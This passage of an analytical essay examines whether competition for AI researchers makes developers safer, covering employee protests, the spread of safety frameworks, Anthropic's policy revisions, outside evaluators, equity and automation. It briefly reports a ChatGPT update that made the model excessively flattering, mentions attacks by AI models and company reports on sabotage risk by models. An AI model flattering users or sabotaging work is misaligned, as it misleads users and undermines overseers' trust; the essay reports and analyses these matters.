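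How much a company had to give up explains more of the results. Google gave up a small contract in 2018 and kept a larger and more politically sensitive one in 2026. OpenAI created a committee but did not hand over a fifth of its computing power. Anthropic's response to criticism followed the same pattern. It had been privately promoting a draft federal law under which only the federal government, with a court's approval, could stop a developer from training a dangerous model. After an outcry, it offered to let states set standards for outside evaluators and regulate emergency shut-off switches, according to Wiblin. It did not offer to let them halt training. It isn't clear how much of the outcry came from Anthropic's own staff.

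Employees' requests succeed easily when managers already agree, but those successes are weak evidence of employees' power. The strongest evidence would be an expensive safety practice that leaders opposed, adopted because their researchers were about to leave, and kept after the anger had faded. None of these cases fits that description. Maven comes closest, since Google gave way despite its commercial plans and kept its word for more than six years, but the contract was small and the dispute was about military work.

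| Case | What employees asked | Threat to leave | What the company did | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract; never build technology for war | Moderate: about 4,000 signed, several resigned | Let the contract lapse; ruled out weapons | Until February 2025 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman; directors to resign | Very strong: over 90% signed, and Microsoft offered jobs | Agreed within a week | Yes |
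| OpenAI safety departures, 2024 | Promised computing power; more priority for safety | Carried out, by a small number of people | Disbanded the team; created a board committee | The committee has; nobody rebuilt the team |
| OpenAI, Pentagon deal, early 2026 | Refuse autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Weak: mostly signatures, one prominent resignation | Signed, then added wording on surveillance | Too early to say |
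| Google, classified work, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Weak: over 600 signed, a handful resigned | Signed within hours | No concession to the main request |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government help in developing ways to pace AI | None | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Endorsement continues; so does training |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing specific | Carried out, by one person | No known change | Not applicable |
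| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A slowdown across the industry | Carried out, by one person | Amodei called for pacing days later; cause uncertain | Too early to say |
| Dismissed OpenAI staff, October 2026 | Outside auditors, monitorable models, clear rules for staff | None, since they had already lost their jobs | Repeated its promise on auditors; announced no new rules | Evaluators had some access by December |

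## Whether rivals copy safer practice

Competition for researchers makes the industry safer only if rivals respond to a careful developer by becoming more careful. Rivals have followed Anthropic's lead more than once since 2023. The other leading developers now have written safety policies like the one Anthropic published first, and OpenAI has started to give outside evaluators access. But governments were asking for much the same things at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much competition for staff contributed.

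### When copying pays

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), studied employers whose staff care about the organisation's *mission*, meaning anything they value about the work apart from their pay. In their model, a worker's effort is the probability that her project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to a worker who shares the mission, and she also gets a bonus for it. If she has no better job to go to, and the employer values success more than she does, the most profitable arrangement for the employer is

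bonus = (π − θ) / 2

effort = (π + θ) / 2

If π = 0.6, a worker who doesn't care about the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time, so she is cheaper and more productive. But AI researchers usually have good alternatives. When they do, the employer must pay the bonus that would match those alternatives, minus θ, and it gains from their commitment to the mission only through lower pay.

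Workers and employers who share a mission can always produce more together than with mismatched partners, so they tend to pair up. How they divide the gain depends on whether there are more workers or more jobs. Besley and Ghatak assume that the side in short supply keeps all of it.

As an invented example, suppose there are 5,000 AI researchers and five developers that need 1,000 each. Every developer pays all its researchers the same wage, normally $1 million a year. Suppose also that 1,500 of the researchers (30%) would accept 10% less to work for a safe developer. The first developer to become safe can fill all its posts from that group at $900,000 each, saving $100 million a year.

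If a second developer becomes safe, the two need 2,000 researchers, but only 1,500 care about safety. The other 500 they hire want the full $1 million. Neither developer can keep paying $900,000, because its staff would leave for the other, so both end up paying $1 million. The first developer loses its saving, and the second gains nothing by copying. A developer that expects this won't copy. The result is sorting, with researchers who care about safety working at the one safe developer while the other four developers carry on as before.

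If 60% of researchers cared about safety, two safe developers could fill their 2,000 posts from 3,000 willing people, and both would keep the discount. With a third safe developer, the number of posts would equal the number of willing researchers, and pay could settle anywhere between $900,000 and $1 million. With a fourth, there would be more posts than willing researchers, and all four developers would lose the discount.

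The example assumes that all researchers are equally good. Suppose instead that each one who cares about safety is worth $200,000 a year more to an employer than one who doesn't. A second developer then has a reason to copy the safer practice even if doing so saves nothing on pay. If 30% of researchers care about safety, the second developer starts with about 125 of them, because four developers share the 500 whom the first safe developer did not hire. After it copies, the two safe developers have 750 each. The 625 it gains are worth an extra $125 million a year. The table continues the calculation and assumes that no developer raises its pay instead of copying.

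| Number of safe developers | Researchers who care at each safe developer | Yearly gain to the latest one to become safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $240 million, including $100 million in lower pay |
| 2 | 750 | $125 million |
| 3 | 500 | $100 million |
| 4 | 375 | $75 million |
| 5 | 300 | $60 million |

A practice that costs each developer $50 million a year would spread to all five. One that costs $90 million would stop at three, and one that costs $200 million would stop at the first. If all five adopt a practice, each has 300 researchers who care about it, the same number as before any of them adopted it.

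Besley and Ghatak also consider an employer that can choose its mission. In their example, if the employer can commit to a mission before hiring, it does best to pick one halfway between its own ideal and the worker's, because the worker then needs a smaller bonus. Otherwise, it picks its own ideal once the worker has joined. Safety-minded recruits might therefore pull a developer towards more caution, but only if it can make promises it can't take back.

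### How the safety policies spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and would pause if it couldn't. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy detailed ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for more dangerous ones, but left the higher levels largely undefined.

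Four of its rivals later published something similar.

| Developer | Policy | First published | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Rates models from low to critical on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy; no release above medium after safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Sets "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research, with early-warning tests for each |
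| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons; no release of high-risk models, and a halt to development of critical-risk ones |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft in February 2025, final version that August | Covers malicious use and loss of control |

Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the race to the top, and claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, which is longer than "a few months" suggests.

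Meta took much longer. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, put the gap at 17 months in an April 2025 essay arguing that people shouldn't rely on a race to the top.

The dates also fit a deadline that the developers had agreed with governments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. All five developers signed. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened, and Meta published its own a week before the Paris one. xAI produced its draft that month. For Meta and xAI, the deadline explains the timing better than recruitment does, because both had promised to publish by February 2025 whether or not any researcher had turned them down.

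OpenAI adopted its policy before the Seoul summit, so it is the best candidate for a policy copied because of competition. But the British government had already asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its own summit in November 2023. OpenAI had also just dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, which gave it reasons to reassure staff, customers and politicians. Nor was Anthropic alone in promoting such policies. In 2023, before he joined the company, Karnofsky had worked with METR to develop them and pitch them to developers. OpenAI may therefore have accepted the same proposal as Anthropic three months later, rather than copied Anthropic.

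Anthropic's example may still have influenced the slower companies indirectly. The Seoul promises closely resembled its policy, since signatories had to define intolerable levels of risk and say how they would stay below them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did. They add that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once the law requires developers to publish a framework, a developer's framework can make it stand out to recruits only if it is better than its rivals' frameworks.

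A written policy is also easier to copy than what a developer does under it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include *classifiers*, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI switched on stronger biological safeguards when it released an agent that it thought might reach the "high" level in its own framework. This was a change in practice, and customers probably didn't demand it, because classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and annoy paying users. But OpenAI might have made the change even if Anthropic had done nothing, because the two companies' models had reached similar abilities at about the same time, and each company was following a policy that called for more protection at that point.

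### The developers that don't follow

Adler accepts that competition can make products better behaved. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, users complained and OpenAI hurried to fix it. A rival with the same fault would have had to fix it too. He also acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that a race to the top would be enough.

He objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough. Customers notice flattery but not whether a developer has tested if its model could help someone make bioweapons, so a developer can be slow to adopt such tests without losing much business. He therefore wants governments to set minimum practices for every frontier developer.

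The developer slowest to adopt safer practice can have a large effect on the overall risk. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a fifth, careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9%. If competition leads the four careful developers to halve their own risks, it falls to about 7%. If a rule instead brings the careless developer down to a 1% risk, it falls to about 5%.

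Competition for talent puts the least pressure on the developers that are slowest to adopt safer practice. In the sorting example, the last developer to copy had the least to gain, and xAI kept hiring after its public failures. A rule setting a minimum standard would also help careful developers, because it would impose the same burden on rivals that would otherwise avoid it. The rule would need to cover foreign developers too, or the slowest could be outside its reach.

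### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment had appeared in the previous edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

Anthropic's old promise always had an exception, which later became broader. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a comparable exception to its own framework in April 2025, though it may not have taken the idea from Anthropic. The exception had spread in about six months, faster than the policies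 themselves had reached Google DeepMind or Meta.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was giving up the promise because of the effects it expected competition to have.

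It gave two other reasons. It had found that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the safeguards it expected to need also seemed impossible for a single company to put in place alone. The think tank RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was not currently possible, and would probably need government help.

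The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic remains committed to the ASL-3 safeguards. Protection against theft by states, which the old policy would have required for more capable models, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a list of nonbinding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why it thinks going ahead is justified.

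In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of top research teams, if it clearly leads the field and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. This promise ends if it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and delay its model if necessary. If it has strong evidence that a rival has found a better safeguard, and that the safeguard would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival, it will make "a significant effort" to match it.

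That last commitment is, in effect, a written promise to join a race to the top, and Williams and Freund urge other companies to adopt it. But it covers only safeguards that are affordable and that outsiders can see, and it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything.

### Karnofsky's defence and the reply

Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and had pushed for it for about a year. He thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 requirements made many teams cooperate on classifiers that Anthropic would otherwise have built less well. The next level required defences against states, which he thought the company could achieve only by pausing, perhaps for years, and staff couldn't plan sensibly for that.

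He also thinks the threat of a pause made it harder to be honest. If Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed a serious threshold, it might have to stop work, so everyone had a reason to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure. He also expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to present a case that it had dealt with the risks of a misbehaving model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Karnofsky could reasonably say that a company shouldn't have to make such a fine judgment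 when the answer has such large consequences. A critic could as reasonably say that Anthropic raised the threshold because its models were approaching it, although the company had been voluntarily publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the change and became more positive. They agree that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they value the new reports. But they think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report won't cause the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as fixing a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They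 argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

They also worry that rivals will copy the weaker promise and leave out the reports. Outside reviewers later found that all four leading American developers had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. OpenAI had loosened its policy before version 3.0 appeared in February 2026, so Anthropic can't have started the trend, but because it had the best reputation for safety, its change made weaker commitments easier for others to defend. Some of Anthropic's staff had understood the old promise as firm, but there is no sign that the company feared enough of them would leave to justify keeping it.

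Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it, and allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in its governance, to request outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. It also requires the company to show the complete text to at least 200 people inside the company, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, although the others still get a version with few cuts. Two hundred people were less than 4% of Anthropic's employees that September. The company had good reason to protect secrets as it grew, but most of the researchers who might object to a decision now have slightly less information about it.

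### Outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it. The policies had spread far more slowly.

Anthropic acted on its pledge about a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built. METR can tell the public what kind of information it had to leave out and whether it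 agreed.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at a middle level see less but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest level of access. It does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to remove information to take out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It did so to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable in a race, but it means that competition limits how far outsiders, including job applicants, can check the evaluators' work.

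OpenAI took about two months to act, signing agreements on 16 November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But he thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

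The accord is a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the end of September. Among other things, they agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord can't explain Altman's pledge, which came more than two weeks earlier, but it may explain what OpenAI delivered. A company that has made a demanding promise to the public and an easier one to the government can meet only the easier one and still look respectable.

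That summer's attacks by AI models were probably the main reason for the pledges. After the attacks, both companies needed someone credible to vouch for them, and customers and future shareholders would want that reassurance as much as researchers did. Pressure from staff may also have contributed to the pledges.

The evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who that will be in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. If the developers pay, they may favour evaluators who don't embarrass them.

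OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October is some evidence against the idea that it copied Anthropic to please researchers. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a company mainly concerned with attracting safety-minded people would have tried not to seem to punish contact with evaluators while it was negotiating with them.

### Whether recruiting was a motive

None of these cases has public direct evidence, such as an internal memo in which a developer's managers decide to adopt a safeguard because they are losing candidates to a safer rival. When Anthropic explained how it hoped its policy would influence others, it mentioned industry standards, laws and agreement about risks. It said that rivals would have incentives to improve, but did not name recruitment as one of them.

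The closest thing to testimony comes from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. He says that employees at rival companies pressed their employers to match Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and that rivals tire of hearing why candidates chose Anthropic. But he is describing other companies' motives, and he has an obvious interest in the story. Pressure from existing employees is also different from competition for new hires, though managers may have listened partly because those employees could leave.

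Karnofsky now describes the race as depending more on employees than on the text of a policy. In his account, several companies adopt similar policies, staff who believe in the policy at some of them use it to do something worthwhile, and the other companies then feel pressure to match what outsiders can see. This would explain why the policies spread while practice still varies so much. It also implies that a careless developer would gain little from copying Anthropic's document unless it employed people who cared about carrying it out, and sorting would lead many of those people to work elsewhere.

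The order in which other companies followed Anthropic offers some support for the talent argument. SignalFire found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were losing many more engineers to Anthropic than they gained from it, and these two companies published their policies first. Meta and xAI published last. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had established safety teams and leaders who had talked about catastrophic risk for years, so they would probably have gone first anyway. SignalFire's figures also cover 2023 and 2024 together, and many of the moves must have happened after OpenAI published its policy in December 2023.

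## How equity, growth and automation change employees' leverage

Threatening to leave gives employees leverage over a developer only if they can afford to go and the developer would struggle without them. Both conditions changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic's staff became very rich on paper, and most of them had joined within the previous two years. AI models also took over a growing part of the company's research.

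### Shares that an employee has yet to earn

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, or in *options*, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed when the company grants the options. Both *vest*, or become the employee's, in stages while she stays at the company. If she leaves, she forfeits whatever has not vested. At Anthropic, an employee must stay six months before any stock vests, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

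Suppose a developer promises a new researcher 40,000 shares, a quarter of them after each year she stays. They are worth $20 each when she joins and $80 a year later, when she learns that the company has dropped a safety test she considers essential. If she left then, she would forfeit 30,000 shares worth $2.4 million. A safer rival offers her the same salary and $1.5 million in shares over the next three years, so moving would cost her $900,000. If the price had stayed at $20, she would have forfeited only $600,000 and gained $900,000 by moving.

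The shares also give her a reason not to object while she stays. If delaying the next model cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $320,000 on her 40,000 shares, while a colleague with the same opinions but no shares would lose nothing.

The real increase at Anthropic was far larger than in this example. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would, on average, have about $66 million of stock once it vested, an amount few rivals would replace to hire an ordinary engineer.

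Equity and growth may explain why so few people leave Anthropic. The company told investors in a filing that its "regrettable attrition" was 1% over the year to September 2026, and it credits its culture, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026). Regrettable attrition normally means departures that an employer would have liked to prevent, so total departures were probably higher. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, has another explanation that also fits the low rate. He told CNN that staff could see how fast the company was growing and knew what leaving would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*.

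### The two stock listings

A stock listing lets employees turn shares into cash. Anthropic (2026) closed its initial public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), but then postponed its plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that he thought it would be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

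Most companies impose a *lock-up*, a period after the listing in which insiders can't sell their shares. Anthropic's is unusually loose at first. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results early next year. After that, most will have to schedule each sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

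Once an employee has sold her shares, she no longer loses money when a delay lowers the price. She still has a reason to stay if she has more shares to come, but much of the wealth at Anthropic has already vested. At the end of September, its staff and other option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. That is 61%, up from 51% at the end of June based on IBTimes UK's figures. The other $46 billion still depended on people staying. People who joined in the first few years have probably vested most of their options, while someone who joined in 2025 has a much stronger financial reason to stay.

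The rule about scheduling sales could both strengthen and weaken employees' leverage. Mint reports that the rule should let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff, because staff couldn't trade on what they heard. Better-informed employees can object earlier. But an employee who wants to warn the public about a serious danger can't quickly sell her shares first, so she loses money if the warning lowers the share price.

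OpenAI's employees can't yet sell their shares on a public market, and the prospect of a listing gives them a reason to avoid trouble before then. The share sale pending in 2023 gave many of them a similar reason to want Altman back.

A listing also exposes a company to outside shareholders, who may dislike expensive caution. At Anthropic, they can't vote out managers on their own, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to the company's filing. But they can sell their shares, and if enough of them did so after Anthropic delayed a model, the share price would fall and employees would lose wealth the same day. The employees who are supposed to make the company more careful could then press managers to avoid such delays.

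### People who can afford to leave

Wealth can also free people to leave. In the example above, the researcher would lose $900,000 by moving to the safer rival. If she already had $20 million in vested shares, this would be less than 5% of her wealth. She could afford to take a poorly paid job at a non-profit, or hire a lawyer before speaking to the press.

Many people at Anthropic may soon be in this position, but outsiders can only estimate the number with models, because the filing does not say what individual employees own. Hill estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and that 5,100, or 96% of the staff, hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million, but it counted only vested shares, which may account for much of the difference.

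Coxon left Anthropic before any of his stock vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as publicity for a powerful product. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that most other researchers who left leading companies over similar worries had stayed for years and cashed out first, though it gives no count. If that is right, shares delay employees' objections, perhaps until after the decision that worried them, but may not prevent them.

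Coxon had less to lose than an employee who had been there for two years. Someone who joined in 2026 received shares at an already high price, while someone who joined in 2024 could be waiting for options that had grown more than sixtyfold in value.

Employees' second chance to sell shares, in early 2027, offers a rough test of whether equity has been keeping unhappy people at Anthropic. If it has, more of them should leave once they have the cash. Some will retire, so the test also depends on whether those who leave join a safer employer and why they say they left.

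### Contracts that delay a move

A *non-compete* term bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids almost all such terms, but British courts can enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Outlook Business reports that John Jumper, who is moving from DeepMind to Anthropic, will probably not start until next year because of a non-compete.

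A contract term that makes a researcher wait months before joining a competitor weakens her threat to leave for one, which is the threat her employer should fear most. By the time she starts the new job, her old employer may have trained her replacement, and some of what she knows will be out of date. She also spends those months away from the work that makes her valuable. She may still be free to join a university or a non-profit such as METR, but her employer's rivals gain much less from that.

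DeepMind's staff may therefore have had less power than might be expected from their skills when they opposed Google's military contract in 2026, because their employment contracts could keep them out of the companies they could most usefully threaten to join. Those restrictions would not have mattered to anyone content to leave the industry.

### A much larger workforce

Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic later grew from about 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, so at least 82% of its staff in September 2026 had joined in that time.

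If newer employees care less about safety, rapid growth could weaken the pressure on managers. Suppose 60% of the first 940 employees would leave over a serious safety failure, but only 20% of those hired later would. The share of the whole workforce that would leave falls from 60% to 27%. The number who would leave still rises, from 564 to about 1,440, but nearly 3,900 others would stay and carry on the work.

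Nobody has published a survey comparing Anthropic's early and later staff, but there are reasons to expect their motives to differ. In 2023 the company's sales were only about $41 million, so people who joined soon afterwards had little reason to expect a fortune. They may have been betting on the shares, but many had easier ways to get rich. By 2026 a recruit could join because she expected the shares to make her rich, whatever she thought about safety.

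Weinberg reports that Anthropic has sought more people with typical technology backgrounds and business ambitions as it has grown, and the company told investors that it planned to hire more sales staff. This hiring would change the average employee's views even if Anthropic chose its researchers as before. That change is less of a problem for the talent argument, which depends on the researchers.

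In the summer of 2026, Amodei reportedly expressed worry that new talent was coming to Anthropic for the money instead of the mission, and this appears to include researchers. The claim comes from one unnamed source who spoke to Axios, and it doesn't show how many such people Anthropic had hired. In November, Amodei told investors that the company had been "very disciplined" about rejecting technically talented people who didn't fit its culture. He was praising his own company to people who might buy its shares, but the two accounts are compatible, since a company has more reason to screen for motives when it pays so well.

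Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*). Candidates can easily guess the right answer, and giving it requires no sacrifice. The question might still deter a few people who are motivated by money, or at least prepare them for that possibility.

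Some later recruits care about safety, as Coxon and Zarkesh show. As a company becomes famous, its reputation may attract more such people, even while higher pay attracts others.

Anthropic's share structure may also preserve some influence for its early staff. thezvi explains that employees will receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they pledge to charity. Early employees will probably hold most of these votes, because they have the most valuable stakes and, according to people who worked there at the time, got more generous donation matching than later recruits do. The founders can combine these votes with their own to overrule the trust that elects most of the board. This gives early employees some power that doesn't depend on threatening to resign, mainly when they agree with the founders.

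### When AI does more of the research

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software that May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If these figures keep rising, the company may need fewer researchers, and threatening to leave may give them less leverage.

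Neither figure measures how many researchers Anthropic could do without. A researcher who asks Claude to write a program may still be the only person who knows which program is worth writing. The company used its own models to rate who led the work, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Counts of code also depend heavily on definitions. CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* reported in late 2025 that Claude was helping to write 90% of the company's code. That earlier figure is presumably higher because "helping to write" covers more than writing.

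Automation could make the remaining researchers more valuable. Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally good researchers and AI takes over 80% of each one's work. If they spend all their time on the other 20%, the developer can in principle do five times as much research. If 200 of them then leave over safety concerns, the developer loses a fifth of its research, which is as much as all 1,000 produced before automation.

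If the developer has only enough computing power to double its research, it needs 400 researchers, so 200 could leave without slowing it down. Automation therefore gives researchers more leverage when their time is the bottleneck and less when computing power is.

There is some evidence for each possibility. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more, and researchers elsewhere have quarrelled over access to computing power. But Anthropic had more than 600 open roles in November 2026, and told investors that competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense and had escalated significantly, according to The Free Press Journal. A company with researchers to spare would not compete so hard for more. Many of the openings were probably outside research, though, which weakens the evidence that Anthropic still needs researchers.

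Researchers' bargaining power also depends on who can do the work that AI leaves to people. Experts are as hard to replace as ever if AI handles the routine tasks but not the difficult judgments. If AI also gives good advice on those judgments, a competent newcomer could take over from an expert who resigns. Researchers could then lose much of their bargaining power long before AI can do the whole job.

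Anthropic intends to automate much more. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's IPO filing, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warns that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". People who can find such flaws should become more valuable as AI does more of the work, but only to a developer willing to slow down and look for them.

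Some people who worry about AI safety think employees are the last real constraint on developers. In their view, customers preferred fast, permissive models to cautious ones, governments moved too slowly, and companies loosened their own promises. They think employees can still refuse to keep building models unless developers accept their conditions, but will lose this power as AI does more of the work, because developers will then depend less on researchers and more on whoever pays for the computers. One guess from an early 2026 version of this argument was that safety researchers might remain scarce for only another 12 to 18 months, and that stock listings would make lasting commitments even harder to win.

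Little evidence supports the guess. Critics reply that safety researchers never had much power of their own, because developers employ them largely to keep the best capability researchers happy. If so, automating safety research would not greatly change employees' leverage, which would last until AI could replace the capability researchers. "Last constraint" is also too strong, since the security incidents of 2026 made developers pause work that employees' objections alone had not stopped.

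Still, a researcher who expects to lose her bargaining power has a reason to use it soon, and she can ask for safer practice or for more money. Axios reports that some researchers think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running out, and mentions this as one reason they are moving for money.
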